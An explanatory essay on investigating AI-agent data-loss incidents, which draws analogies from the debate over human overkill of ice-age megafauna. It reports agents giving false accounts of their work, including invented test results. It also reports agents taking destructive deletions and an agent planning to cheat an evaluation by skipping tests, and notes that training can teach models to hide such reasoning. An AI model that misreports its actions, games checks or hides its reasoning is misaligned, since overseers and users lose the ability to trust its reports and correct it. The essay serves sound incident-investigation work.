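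An investigator can't tell from a log of commands alone whether the agent ignored an instruction or had lost it. Harnesses compact long sessions, and an instruction can drop out of the model's input in the process. Zhong and colleagues point out that a better model alone can't solve this, because it can't follow an instruction it no longer has. To tell which happened, the investigator needs the model's full input at the moment of the request.

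Filling in the last column is the hardest part. If nothing in the records could count against a candidate cause, the investigator can't test it yet, however likely it seems.

### Saving the records that expire

Providers delete some of these records on a schedule. Ezell and colleagues reported that, as of May 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements to store no data by default. Because providers revise their terms and individual contracts differ, an investigator should check the account's current terms on the first day and ask the provider in writing to suspend any deletion. If the customer has a no-storage agreement, the only copy may be on the user's own machine.

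Responding to the incident can destroy other records sooner. Restoring a snapshot overwrites the damaged files, and changing a password or permission erases the setting the agent used. The investigator should copy the state of the affected tools before anyone repairs them, unless the delay would make the loss worse. The investigator should also copy the agent's session before anyone asks the agent to explain itself, because the questions and answers lengthen the session and may cause the harness to compact it.

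The provider's logs come next, followed by the exact versions and settings of the model, harness and tools, which an automatic update can replace overnight. Public documentation can usually wait, although Ezell and colleagues recommend linking to an archived copy from the time of the incident. They also recommend putting a redacted version of the logs in the incident report and keeping the complete one for investigators, because full logs often contain personal or confidential data.

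### What 290 public reports show about causes

Earlier cases can suggest which candidate causes to look for. Zhong and colleagues, whose study supplied the 40% figure for unrecoverable cases, collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. This total excludes duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly requested the destructive action. Of the 290 reports, 205 were issues on GitHub, where programmers share code and report faults. The rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of security flaws. The researchers classed 158 reports as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrated attacks and 83 as weaknesses with no demonstrated harm.

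The researchers first analysed 100 reports by hand and defined categories of cause. An AI agent then labelled all 290 reports, and the researchers reviewed its labels and refined the definitions. They could compare the agent's labels with their own on the first 100 reports, but a fresh sample would have been a harder test because those reports had also shaped the categories.

| Role | Reports naming it as a cause | Share of 290 | Most common failing |
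|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 168 | 58% | An action that did not match the user's intent (130) |
| Harness | 218 | 75% | Safeguards that failed (147) |
| User | 105 | 36% | Letting actions run without review (80) |

The shares total 169% because a report can name more than one cause. Since 168 and 218 add up to 386, at least 96 of the 290 reports name both the model and the harness. In one case, a Cursor user turned off delete protection so that the agent could clear out duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. The user's decision, the protection's all-or-nothing design and the model's choice of files may all have contributed, but a count of causes doesn't show how much of the loss is due to each.

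The table's 75% for harnesses is therefore the share of cases involving a harness fault, not the harness's share of the blame. If 100 losses each needed both a wrong request from the model and a missing check in the harness, the model and the harness would both score 100%. The counts give investigators a reason to examine the harness even after finding a fault in the model, because the two kinds of fault so often appear together.

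The figure for users, 105, is the easiest to misread because Zhong and colleagues counted users only as reviewers of the agent's requests, either because they let everything through or because the prompts told them too little. An ambiguous task, a forgotten token or a missing backup would not count. The study also left out losses that the user had asked for, so the figure does not measure how often people contribute to losses in general.

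The sources probably bias the figures too. People use GitHub issues to report software problems to developers, which should favour complaints about harnesses. The 83 weaknesses had not yet harmed anyone. Claude Code accounts for 97 reports and Cursor for 37, but we can't infer which is safer without knowing how much people used each product. Harms that no one noticed and cases that companies settled privately are missing. Hoffmann describes a related bias in the AI Incident Database, which relies on journalism and so over-represents incidents that attract attention.

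### The dispute over kill sites

In the extinction debate, the most direct trace of hunting is a kill site, where stone tools lie among the bones of an animal that people killed or butchered. The North American argument centres on Clovis people, who lived about 13,000 years ago and made distinctive stone spear points. If they hunted about 35 genera of large mammals to extinction, they might have left many kill sites.

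In *A requiem for North American overkill*, Grayson and Meltzer (2003) accepted only 14 sites as secure evidence of hunting. Twelve contained mammoths and two contained mastodons, an extinct relative of elephants. No secure site showed people killing a horse or a camel, although horse fossils from the period are more common than those of mammoths or mastodons. They could not attribute this to a lack of searching, since archaeologists prize such sites and look hard for them. Late Pleistocene Europe, by contrast, has many sites that record the hunting of large mammals.

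Paul Martin, who proposed the overkill hypothesis, had answered that the extinctions happened too quickly to leave much evidence. Grayson and Meltzer objected that this treated a lack of evidence as support, which made the hypothesis untestable. They also accused Martin of a double standard, because he cited the abundant remains of moas, New Zealand's giant flightless birds, as evidence of hunting there.

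Stuart Fiedel and Gary Haynes replied in 2004 that the "burial" of overkill was premature. They accepted the evaluation of the sites but disputed what it implied. According to Grayson and Meltzer's rejoinder, *North American overkill continued?* (2004), Fiedel and Haynes argued that sites in eastern North America had not yielded butchered carcasses of elk, deer, bear or woodland bison from the last 11,700 years either. This implies that even ordinary hunting seldom leaves a carcass for archaeologists to find. Grayson and Meltzer answered that deer remains are extremely abundant at those sites. The two sides may have been counting different things, since a bone at a camp shows that people ate deer, even if no carcass survives where they killed it.

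In *Why are there so few ice age megafaunal kill sites?*, the palaeoecologist Jacquelyn Gill (2015) explained why few kill sites might survive. Bones last only if sediment buries them quickly, and acidic soil dissolves them. Scavengers carry off what hunters leave, and hunters take their tools home. Gill favours a human cause but admitted having no data on this, and called the scarcity of sites the best argument against it. A reader who had worked on excavations replied that butchers must resharpen stone knives, which leaves tiny flakes even if they take the knives home. But when the same reader helped to dig up a young mammoth with cut marks, fine sieving of the soil produced only one doubtful flake.

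### Asking how many traces to expect

Both sides needed an estimate of how many sites each hypothesis predicts. *The Associational Critique of Quaternary Overkill and why it is Largely Irrelevant* (Surovell and Grund, 2012) uses models based on the age of the extinctions, the size of human populations and the rate at which remains decay. It concludes that evidence of hunting should be rare in Australia, moderately common in North America and abundant in New Zealand, much as archaeologists have found. It also concludes that scarce evidence of hunting fits nearly every other hypothesis as well as it fits overkill, so the scarcity can't be used to choose between them.

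Their reasoning can be written as a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable a piece of evidence is under each of two explanations:

$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{explanation A})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{explanation B})}$$

A likelihood ratio near 1 means the evidence barely favors either explanation. Suppose a log shows no approval for a deletion, and either nobody asked the user (A) or the user approved it (B). Under A, the entry would always be missing. If the harness records 95% of approvals, the entry would be missing only 5% of the time under B, so the ratio is 1/0.05, or 20, which is strong evidence that nobody asked. If the harness records only 10% of approvals, the ratio is 1/0.9, or about 1.1, and the missing entry is almost no evidence either way. The investigator should therefore find out how reliably a system records an event before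 drawing conclusions from a missing record.

Surovell and Grund's argument about decay is persuasive on why kill sites are rare, but less so on why the known ones contain mammoths and mastodons rather than horses and camels. One supporter of overkill suggested that smaller bones are more fragile, but Grayson and Meltzer replied that camels and giant ground sloths hardly had small, fragile bones. Wolfe and Broughton (2021), in *More on overkill, the associational critique, and the North American megafaunal record*, challenged the pattern itself. They looked only at the period when people and the animals overlapped, and found that the more common a species is as a fossil, the more often it appears at kill or scavenging sites, whether or not it later died out. By that measure, extinct animals were not under-represented. Part of the disagreement is therefore about which fossils to include in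 the comparison.

Too strict a standard of proof can also exclude genuine traces. Mackie and Haas (2021), in *Estimating the frequency of coincidental spatial associations*, examined 31 sites where stone tools lay with the remains of mammoths or their relatives but which archaeologists had not generally accepted as kill or butchery sites. To estimate how many such finds chance alone would produce, they simulated 1,000 random squares of the United States, each 55 km across, and placed animal remains, Clovis sites and stray spear points in them at realistic densities, mostly near water. They then counted the overlaps and scaled the result up to the habitable part of ice-age North America. Chance produced about nine associations, with 95% of runs giving between 5 and 14. On this estimate, between 17 and 26 of the 31 are genuine, although the method can't identify which.

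The result depends heavily on accounting for water. When Mackie and Haas scattered the sites without regard to it, they expected fewer than one coincidence on the continent. That was clearly too low, since at least three of the 31 sites contain spear points of a later type. Another shared factor, such as river sediment that buries both bones and tools, could raise the number further, although Mackie and Haas deliberately chose several other figures that made coincidences more likely.

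Office hours can make an agent's sessions coincide with deletions it didn't cause. If a company runs an agent only during the 40 working hours of a 168-hour week, a deletion at a random time would have a 24% chance of falling within those hours. But employees also make most of their mistakes during working hours, so most accidental deletions will coincide with an agent session, whether or not the agent was involved. An overlap in time is therefore weak evidence until the investigator has worked out how often it would occur anyway.

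Later evidence about diet does not depend on kill sites. *Mammoth featured heavily in Western Clovis diet* (2024) reports measurements of stable isotopes, forms of an element whose proportions in the body reflect what a person ate, from the only known Clovis individual, an 18-month-old child. The measurements suggest that mammoth was the largest source of protein in the mother's diet, followed by elk and then bison or camel. This finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that Clovis people rarely ate mammoth, but it concerns one mother in one region. A broader study, described in McMaster University's *First Americans hunted largest game through Western Hemisphere, researchers find* (2026), examined 50 archaeological sites and concluded that early peoples from Alaska to South America mainly hunted the largest animals available.

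Evidence that Clovis people ate mammoth doesn't show that they killed it. In Popular Archaeology's *Were Clovis foragers in Late Pleistocene North America big-game hunters*, the archaeologist Metin Eren argues that researchers can't currently distinguish hunting from scavenging at these sites. Meltzer thinks that Clovis people probably did both. Isotopes can't distinguish them either, because meat from a mammoth that died naturally leaves the same signature. Even proof of regular hunting would not show that people killed mammoths faster than the animals could breed.

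### What a logged command shows

A logged command can be a better trace than a kill site because it may record the destructive act itself. But a service's log may show only which token was used for a request, and anyone who held that token could have sent it. To attribute the request to the agent, the investigator should find the matching tool call in the harness's log.

An investigator may also learn little about a command's effects from its text. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a routine-looking instruction to run a setup script, which executes whatever code the script contains. If somebody edits the script, a previously harmless command can become destructive. An investigator who has only the command should look for a separate record of which files changed, and preserve the version of the script that ran.

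Even a complete log of an agent's actions doesn't establish why the agent took them. The command that deleted the home directory would look the same whether the model forgot to mark the tilde as a literal character, obeyed a planted instruction or decided to clear the disk.

### The agent's own account

Investigators often ask the agent for the missing explanation. Zhong and colleagues recorded how agents reacted in reports of incidents and demonstrated attacks. In 68% of the cases where the reaction was known, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened. It recognised the harm and apologised in 21%, and gave a false account in 11%, including invented test results and recovery steps. Anyone trying to recover data should check an agent's advice before following it, because a wrong step can overwrite what remains.

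The researchers describe the false accounts as lies, but it is hard to tell from a public report whether an agent lied or was unaware of what had happened. Just after erasing a file, one agent announced that no problems had occurred. Zhong and colleagues give this as an example of an agent that could not see the effects of its own command. To judge whether a false statement was more than a mistake, an investigator needs to know what output the tools had returned before the agent made it. If the model's input already included the error message, ignorance is unlikely to explain the false statement.

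Agents seem to overlook some of the damage they cause because they lack information about it. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that shows an agent which files each command changed and lets it undo the changes. On 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents using YoloFS noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes appeared to fit the task, so showing them to the agent was not enough.

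An apology is weak evidence that the agent caused the harm. It shows that the model's input now includes the harm, often because an angry user has just described it. An explanation is more useful if the investigator can check part of it. Crane's agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. If so, the log should contain no earlier lookup that identified the volume as production, and the reasoning before the request might mention staging. A lookup that returned "production" would be strong evidence against the explanation. By contrast, in one of the reports Zhong and colleagues collected, an agent told its user that it becomes absorbed in a problem and skips checking the rules. A single session gives the model little basis for such a claim about its general habits.

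Reasoning written before the action deserves more weight, because the loss had not yet happened and could not have influenced it. Ezell and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bowen Baker and others, in which an OpenAI agent's written reasoning contained a plan to cheat an evaluation by skipping tests. A plan that precedes a matching action is good evidence that the action was not accidental. But the written reasoning is not a complete record of what produced the action. A 2023 study by Miles Turpin and others, also cited by Ezell and colleagues, found that written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its answer.

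Baker's group found that penalising a model during training for reasoning about cheating can teach it to hide that reasoning and keep cheating. If the developer trained the model this way, a trace with no sign of a bad plan is weaker evidence that there was none. The investigator should ask the developer whether it used such training and file the answer with the system documents, because it affects how much weight to give every trace from that model.

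## Putting events in order when the record has gaps

A cause has to come before its effect, so an investigator can rule out any candidate that began after the loss, however suspicious it looks. Chronology can't show that a remaining candidate caused the loss, because events that had nothing to do with the loss also came before it.

Ruling something out this way requires knowing when the loss happened, and often nobody saw it. Palaeontologists have worked on that problem for decades.

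### Why the last fossil is too early

To date an extinction, researchers start from the last appearance date, the age of the species' youngest known remains. To date human arrival, they start from the first appearance date, the age of the oldest accepted trace of people in a region. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2013) point out in *Rapid megafaunal extinction following human arrival throughout the New World* that both dates are biased, since the true extinction usually came later than the record suggests and the true arrival earlier. The youngest mammoth found was almost certainly not the last mammoth, and the first person to enter a valley probably left nothing that archaeologists have found. Animals that lived alongside people for centuries can therefore appear to have died out before people came.

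An incomplete fossil record tends to make a species seem to disappear earlier than it did. This is called the Signor-Lipps effect, after the two researchers who described it in 1982. The effect is worse for a species that declines slowly, because fewer animals are left to become fossils near the end.

Separately, laboratory dating errors can make a bone look too old or too young. They are especially likely to distort a last appearance date, because it is the most extreme date in the set. *Retreat and extinction of the Late Pleistocene cave bear* applied seven statistical methods to 207 dates in three versions of the analysis. The versions differed in how they treated a specimen from Stajnia Cave that had two conflicting dates. Most methods gave similar results in all three, but one put the latest plausible extinction at about 25,500 years ago in one version and about 9,000 years ago in the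 other two.

### How far to extend the record

The gaps between known finds give some idea of how long a species could have survived after the last one. Strauss and Sadler (1989), in *Classical Confidence Intervals and Bayesian Probability Estimates*, turned this into a formula:

$$a = (1-C)^{-1/(n-1)} - 1$$

Here $n$ is the number of finds, $C$ is the confidence level, and $a$ is how far to extend the observed range, as a proportion of its length. Gingerich and Uhen give a simple derivation in *Classical Confidence Intervals for Temporal Ranges*. Suppose the finds fall at random over the species' true range, of length $T$, and cover an observed range of length $R$. One find marks the end of the range that isn't in question. Each of the others has a chance of $R/T$ of falling within the observed range, so the chance that all of them do is $(R/T)^{n-1}$. This chance shrinks as $T$ grows, and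 the 95% bound is the value of $T$ at which it reaches 5%.

| Number of finds | Extension at 95% confidence, as a share of the observed range |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1,900% |
| 4 | 171% |
| 6 | 82% |
| 10 | 39% |
| 20 | 17% |
| 50 | 6% |

In an invented case where ten finds span 1,000 years, the bound lies 394 years after the last find. With four finds over the same span, it lies 1,714 years after. The 95% describes how often the procedure would capture the true end if researchers used it many times, not the probability that this species had died out by the bound.

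Strauss and Sadler tried the method on ammonites, extinct relatives of squid, from Seymour Island in Antarctica. After the original survey, Sadler mapped more of the rock near the top of the ammonites' ranges and found specimens above their previous limits.

The formula assumes that finds are scattered randomly and evenly through the range. A dwindling species violates this assumption because its remains become rarer toward the end of the range. *Optimal estimators of the position of a mass extinction* (Wang, Chudzicki and Everson, 2009) found in simulations that uneven recovery strongly biased the estimates from every method studied and made the confidence intervals less reliable.

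### Giving recent finds more weight

Bradshaw, Cooper and colleagues (2011), in *Robust estimates of extinction time in the geological record*, designed a method for this situation. Its full name is Gaussian-resampled, inverse-weighted McInerny, or GRIWM, and it works as follows:

1. Take the two youngest dates and calculate the number of finds per year between them. Count forward from the youngest until the chance of going so long without another find, at that rate, drops to 5%. This gives one estimate of the extinction date.
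2. Repeat the calculation with the three youngest dates, then the four youngest, and so on until it includes the whole series.
3. Average the estimates, weighting each by one divided by the time between the youngest and oldest dates used. Estimates from short, recent series count most.
4. Redraw every date at random from a bell-shaped distribution around its measured age, as wide as the laboratory's error, and repeat the first three steps. Do this 10,000 times and take the middle 95% of the results as the range.

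Suppose three fossils are 12,000, 12,100 and 12,400 years old. GRIWM estimates that extinction came 148 years after the last find from the two youngest fossils, and 398 years after it from all three. It weights these estimates by 1/100 and 1/400, which gives an average of 198 years. Strauss and Sadler's formula would allow 1,389 years for the same fossils. The difference arises largely because GRIWM treats the observed rate of finds as exact, which is a strong assumption with only three fossils.

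Bradshaw and colleagues tested GRIWM on simulated fossils whose extinction date they had set. It was the least biased of five methods in three of the five patterns they tried. In all three, fossils became rarer towards extinction. A version without the redrawing step did better when fossils stayed common until, or nearly until, extinction. *Uncertainties in dating constrain model choice for inferring extinction time* (Saltré, Brook and colleagues, 2015), a later comparison, also favoured GRIWM, but several of its authors had helped invent the method.

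The comparison's lead author, Frédérik Saltré, has since helped identify a serious weakness in GRIWM. Researchers convert radiocarbon years to calendar years with a calibration curve, and the resulting errors are often lopsided or have several peaks. Herrando-Pérez and Saltré (2024), in *Estimating extinction time using radiocarbon dates*, therefore call GRIWM inappropriate for radiocarbon dates. Their replacement, CRIWM, uses the full calibrated distribution of each date, and they report that it cuts the gap between true and estimated extinction times to a quarter.

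### Did the animals die out before people came?

The choice of method can reverse the apparent order of events. In 2013, Lima-Ribeiro and Diniz-Filho compared the youngest fossils with the oldest archaeology at sites across the Americas. On average, the animals seemed to have disappeared 350 years before people arrived in North America and 1,235 years before they arrived in South America. But most of the extinction dates were each based on a single fossil. Johnson and colleagues used GRIWM to reanalyse the 17 cases with at least four dates for both animals and people, and found an average overlap of 1,570 years.

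The reanalysis is more convincing than the original because it deals with a known bias. But it uses only 17 of 201 comparisons, and it applies GRIWM to radiocarbon dates, so somebody should repeat it with CRIWM. Where the confidence ranges for extinction and arrival overlap, the dates neither rule out people as a cause nor show that people and animals met.

Continental averages can also hide differences between regions. In *Spatially explicit analysis sheds new light on the Pleistocene megafaunal extinction*, Emery-Wetherell, McHorse and Davis (2017) used 95 last appearances of megafauna and 75 first appearances of humans to map the timing of each across North America, estimating dates between sites from those nearby. In Alaska, megafauna disappeared from the record 1,000 to 4,000 years before people appeared in it. Around the Great Lakes, the two overlapped for at least 3,000 years on one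 model and 7,000 on another. When the researchers allowed for missing evidence by moving every extinction 700 years later and every human arrival 700 years earlier, people and megafauna overlapped everywhere except Alaska.

If the Alaskan dates are right, people didn't cause the disappearance there. They may still have caused it around the Great Lakes, but the result there is evidence against one version of overkill, in which hunters wiped out the animals within about 800 to 1,600 years of arriving. The long overlap would fit a slower decline under human pressure or a change of climate that reached the region late. Emery-Wetherell and colleagues suggest that cooling began the decline and that people may have finished it in some places.

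In *Test of Martin's overkill hypothesis using radiocarbon dates on extinct megafauna*, Surovell, Pelton and colleagues (2016) looked for the start of the decline instead of its end. They expected the animals to decline first in eastern Beringia, the region around Alaska where people entered the Americas, then in the rest of the United States, and last in South America.

| Region | Estimated start of decline (years ago) |
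|---|---|
| Eastern Beringia | 15,000–13,300 |
| Contiguous United States | 13,200–12,900 |
| South America | 13,900–12,600 |

Beringia probably came first, as predicted. The order of the United States and South America is unclear because the date range for the United States falls entirely within the one for South America. Surovell and colleagues report a good match with the first significant evidence of people only for the areas south of Beringia.

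Both studies therefore find that the northern animals declined early, with no archaeological evidence of people from that time. Emery-Wetherell and colleagues attribute the decline to climate. Surovell and colleagues treat it as a sign that people had arrived. That may be true, but then the decline can't also be independent evidence that people caused it. The dates for Alaska aren't settled either. Bradshaw and colleagues put human arrival there at about 12,000 radiocarbon years ago and the mammoths' extinction at about 11,150, which would mean that people and mammoths overlapped. More securely dated early sites in Alaska would help settle the dates more than another statistical method would.

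### Late survivors and a disputed first arrival

Recent finds have put both ends of the chronology in doubt. In *3,500 years BP* (2025), Faria, Carvalho and colleagues dated eight teeth of extinct mammals from Brazil, including a sabre-toothed cat and giant ground sloths. All eight were younger than the usual extinction date of around 11,000 years ago, and the youngest, from a relative of the llama, was about 3,500 radiocarbon years old. The team concluded that overkill is not a plausible explanation for the extinctions in South America.

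The proportions of carbon and nitrogen in the teeth suggest that their collagen, the protein used for dating, was well preserved. But one laboratory produced all eight dates, and some earlier claims of late survival have not held up. HeritageDaily's *Evidence for human involvement in extinction of megafauna in the late Pleistocene* (2019) describes how researchers re-dated a giant ground sloth from Argentina with better techniques and concluded that such animals had not survived there well beyond the ice age. Even if the Brazilian dates are right, they show when the last animals died, not when the decline began. They would be hard to reconcile with rapid extermination everywhere but could fit a long decline under hunting.

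Material can also move after it forms. McMaster University's *Ancient DNA suggests woolly mammoths roamed the Earth more recently* reports that DNA in soil suggests mammoths and horses survived in the Klondike, in north-western Canada, until about 9,000 years ago and perhaps until 5,700 years ago. The researchers caution that erosion can carry old DNA into younger soil, which would make the animals seem to have survived longer than they did.

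The same possibility is central to a dispute over when people reached South America. Archaeologists have long dated Monte Verde, a site in southern Chile, to about 14,500 years ago. In *A mid-Holocene age for Monte Verde challenges the timeline of human colonization*, Surovell (2026) argued that the site is at most 8,200 years old, because a layer of volcanic ash from 11,000 years ago lies beneath the archaeological layer. On this account, the older dates come from ancient wood that a stream washed into a younger site.

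Waters, Halligan and colleagues (2026), in *Geoarchaeological Assessment of the Suggested Middle Holocene Age for Monte Verde II*, replied that there is no such ash beneath the site, and that chemical data suggest the ash sampled nearby comes from a different eruption. They also found no evidence that wood had moved down to the site. In a separate letter, the original excavator Tom Dillehay and colleagues objected that Surovell's team had dated nearby stream banks without digging at the site. They dated the peat directly covering the artefacts to about 14,500 years ago. These objections are strong because the new date depends on matching layers between locations. But as Surovell told National Geographic's *When did humans arrive in the Americas?*, excavation destroys what it uncovers, so nobody can repeat the original dig.

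The order of events doesn't depend much on whether the Monte Verde date is right. If people were there 14,500 years ago, they preceded the decline of South America's large animals by roughly 600 to 1,900 years, based on the dates in Surovell et al. (2016). Without Monte Verde, the gap between arrival and decline is smaller. Either way, other sites show that people and large animals overlapped. Archaeology Magazine's *What Happened to South America's Megafauna?* (2025) reports on 20 sites in Argentina, Chile and Uruguay where people ate giant sloths and giant armadillos between 13,000 and 11,600 years ago. Before trying to settle a disputed date, it is worth checking whether the conclusion depends on it.

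### A timeline for a missing table

If a database read fails with an error saying that the table doesn't exist, the error is direct evidence that the table is gone, so the deletion must have happened before that read. The fossil record can't provide this kind of evidence, because a layer of rock without mammoth bones might mean that there were no mammoths, or only that no bones survived.

In the invented timeline below, somebody or something has deleted a table of customer orders.

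| Recorded time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02 | A customer's request reads the table successfully | Database log |
| 14:05 | An AI agent's session begins | Harness log |
| 14:12 | A scheduled clean-up job runs for 20 seconds | Scheduler log |
| 14:19 | The agent's session ends | Harness log |
| 14:21 | A read fails because the table does not exist | Database log |
| 14:26 | An administrator logs in | Login server log |

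The deletion happened between 14:02 and 14:21. If the clocks agree, nothing the administrator did after logging in at 14:26 could have caused it. The administrator could still have made the loss permanent, for instance by overwriting a backup. The agent and the clean-up job remain possible causes of the deletion.

Another read of the table could tell them apart. If a reporting tool read the table successfully at 14:14, the table was still there after the clean-up job had finished. The investigator should check that the tool read the table itself and not a cache, a stored copy of an earlier result. A cached read at 14:14 may show the table as it was at 13:00 and make it seem to have survived longer than it did, much as old DNA in young soil can do for a species.

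The failed read needs checking too. A "table does not exist" error is good evidence of deletion if the request went to the right database and used the right table name. A timeout or permission error shows only that the request failed.

If the 14:14 read is genuine, it rules out the clean-up job as the direct cause, but the job could have set up a deletion that ran a few minutes later. An agent session that ended before that read, even one from the day before, could have done the same. The investigator can therefore rule out anything that began after the failed read, but not everything that happened before the successful one. The remaining agent activity, from 14:14 to 14:19, doesn't prove that the agent deleted the table. To prove that, the investigator needs the delete command itself or another trace that links the agent to the deletion.

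### Clocks, late discovery and missing logs

The timeline combines logs from four systems, and their clocks may be out of sync. If the login server's clock is eight minutes fast, the administrator actually logged in at 14:18, three minutes before the failed read, and becomes a candidate again. An investigator should exclude an event only if it falls outside the window by more than the possible clock error.

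An investigator can measure the error between two systems' clocks by finding an exchange that both systems recorded. Suppose the harness sent a request to the database at 14:15:03.0 by its own clock and received the reply at 14:15:03.4, while the database recorded the request's arrival at 14:15:01.2. The request must have arrived between the two harness times, so the database's clock was between 1.8 and 2.2 seconds behind the harness's. Within a single system, sequence numbers can give the order of events without relying on a clock.

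Late discovery also widens the window in which the harm could have happened. If nobody notices the missing table until Monday morning, people tend to suspect whatever ran on Sunday night, though they know only that the table was gone by Monday. A program may have tried and failed to read the table on Friday afternoon and recorded the error without alerting anyone. That record would rule out everything that began over the weekend.

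Expired logs can make an event seem more recent than it was, just as a missing early archaeological site can. If a company keeps logs for 30 days, the first surviving entry that shows an agent using a powerful token may be 30 days old, even if the agent has had the token for a year. An investigator who treats that entry as the first use could wrongly conclude that the agent gained access just before the harm. If the record of the last successful read before the harm has expired, the period in which the harm could have happened has no known start, and investigators can't rule out older candidate causes by timing.

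The event under investigation may also have destroyed the logs. At PocketOS, any log stored on the deleted volume would have been lost with the database and its backups. Suppose a system copies its database log to another machine every hour, and someone deletes the volume at 14:50. The surviving copy has no entries after 14:00, although people may have read from the database until 14:50. An investigator who took the last surviving entry as the time of the loss would suspect whatever happened around 14:00. Logs stored elsewhere, such as those of the programs that sent requests to the database, may cover the missing 50 minutes.

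### When to use the statistical bound

Strauss and Sadler's bound is useful mainly when there is no record of a failed read. Suppose users opened a shared file at ten irregular times between 09:00 and 10:30, and somebody found it missing the next day. The observed range is 90 minutes, so the 95% bound is about 35 minutes after the last opening, at 11:05. With only four openings over the same range, the bound would be 13:04. If the investigator then found a failed attempt to open the file at 10:50, they should use that time instead.

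The formula doesn't work for scheduled checks. If a monitoring program confirmed every hour from 09:00 to 12:00 that the file was present, the formula, which assumes the four finds are random, would put the bound after 17:00. But if the 13:00 check found the file missing, the deletion happened between 12:00 and 13:00.

Palaeontologists have the same difficulty with rock that they sample at fixed intervals. In *When to apply confidence intervals (RE Norm MacLeod)*, a message to a palaeontology mailing list, Marshall suggested comparing the average gap between finds with the standard deviation of the gaps, which measures how much they vary. The two should be about equal if the finds are random, whereas the standard deviation is zero if the finds are perfectly regular. He also proposed asking whether sampling twice as often would produce appreciably more finds. If it would, the bound will be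 much too wide, as it is for hourly checks, which fail both tests.

The bound can also be too narrow. Suppose employees opened a file ten times on Friday between 09:00 and 17:00 and then went home. The formula gives a bound of about 20:09, but nobody was there to open the file over the weekend, so it could have survived until Monday. Bursts of reads cause a similar error. If loading one web page triggers ten reads within a second, counting them as ten observations instead of one makes the record look far more complete than it is.

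## Testing whether more exposure brings more loss

Several possible causes often precede a loss, so timing alone can't show which of them contributed. A dose-response pattern, in which more exposure to a cause goes with more of the effect, can help to choose between them. If deletions become more common as companies give agents wider permissions, that is evidence that permissions matter, because deletions would not normally rise with permissions that had no influence on them.

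Loss may not rise with exposure even when the exposure is a real cause. Once a token allows deletion, for example, adding more permissions to it can't make deletion any more possible. Loss can also rise steeply with a harmless factor if that factor rises and falls with the true cause. The results also depend on how researchers measure exposure. In the extinction debate, they have used the arrival of people, the number of people, and how long the local animals had already lived alongside evolutionary relatives of humans, which is one reason their answers differ.

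### The size gradient

The larger the animals, the larger the share of species that died out. Among the largest plant-eaters, only 11 of 57 species survived. The counts below come from Svenning and colleagues and cover the last 129,000 years. They leave out marine mammals and species found only on islands. The percentages are calculated from the counts.

| Adult weight | Species | Extinct | Share lost |
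|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 kg | 3,705 | 27 | 0.7% |
| 1–22 kg | 784 | 25 | 3% |
| 22–45 kg | 86 | 18 | 21% |
| 45–100 kg | 98 | 31 | 32% |
| 100–500 kg | 119 | 65 | 55% |
| 500–1,000 kg | 27 | 15 | 56% |
| 1,000 kg or more | 48 | 40 | 83% |

Body weight measures vulnerability, not exposure, so this isn't a true dose-response curve, though it looks like one. The pattern supports hunting as the cause only if hunting threatens large animals more than other possible causes do. Svenning and colleagues argue that it does, because people preferred large game and because large animals breed slowly, so a population can't easily replace the adults that hunters kill.

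Climate could also explain the gradient. Stewart, Carleton and Groucutt (2021), in *Climate change, not human population growth, correlates with Late Quaternary megafauna declines*, point out that growing seasons shortened near the end of the ice age and that plants may have become less nutritious. Those conditions favoured smaller ruminants such as deer, which can live on a less varied diet, over mammoths and ground sloths.

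Both accounts predict the gradient, so it can't show which is right. The stronger argument from Svenning and colleagues is that the gradient is new. Ice ages came and went for about a million years, some colder than the last, without selectively wiping out large animals. Elephants or their relatives had lived in Europe for 18 million years and in North America for 16 million, through many severe climate changes, before they disappeared.

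### Comparing places and periods

Sandom, Faurby and colleagues (2014), in *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change*, compared 229 countries and similar-sized regions. For each, they calculated the share of mammal species of 10 kg or more that had died out between 132,000 and 1,000 years ago, using 177 extinct species in all. They measured climate by how much temperature and rainfall changed between the coldest part of the last ice age and today. Their human dose had three levels:

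- sub-Saharan Africa, where the animals had evolved alongside humans and their ancestors
- most of Europe and Asia, where earlier relatives such as Neanderthals had lived
- Australia and the Americas, where *Homo sapiens* was the first human species to arrive.

Human history alone accounted for 64% of the variation in losses, and the best climate model for 20%. No country in sub-Saharan Africa lost more than 13% of its large mammals, while only three regions in the last group lost less than 30%. South America and sub-Saharan Africa had similar climate changes but very different losses.

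Neighbouring countries share many species, so the 229 countries are not independent observations. When Sandom and colleagues allowed for this, the human pattern remained, and the link with temperature held only in Europe and Asia. The three levels also nearly coincide with continents, which is a harder problem because any other factor that separates Africa from Eurasia, and Eurasia from the Americas and Australia, would fit the losses almost as well.

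Studies that also follow each place through time are less exposed to this problem. Prescott, Williams and colleagues (2012), in *Quantitative global analysis of the role of climate and people*, divided the history of five landmasses into intervals and looked for the ones in which extinctions peaked. They recorded only whether people had newly arrived, because data on prehistoric population density are too sparse. To allow for uncertain dates, they repeated the analysis with 10,000 sets of extinction dates and 32 sets of arrival dates. For the last 100,000 years, adding human arrival to a model based on climate improved it in all 320,000 combinations. Adding climate to a model based on human arrival improved it for at least 92% of the sets of extinction dates, whichever arrival dates they used.

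The same team also ran the analysis over 700,000 years, in 100,000-year blocks. Climate alone then explained 92.5% of the variation, human arrival alone explained 91.4%, and the two together explained 93.0%. On every landmass, people arrived and extinctions peaked within the same final block, so the model could hardly separate the two causes. A company that compares its yearly losses before and after adopting agents will have the same difficulty if it also changed its backup system that year. Monthly figures might separate the effects of the two changes.

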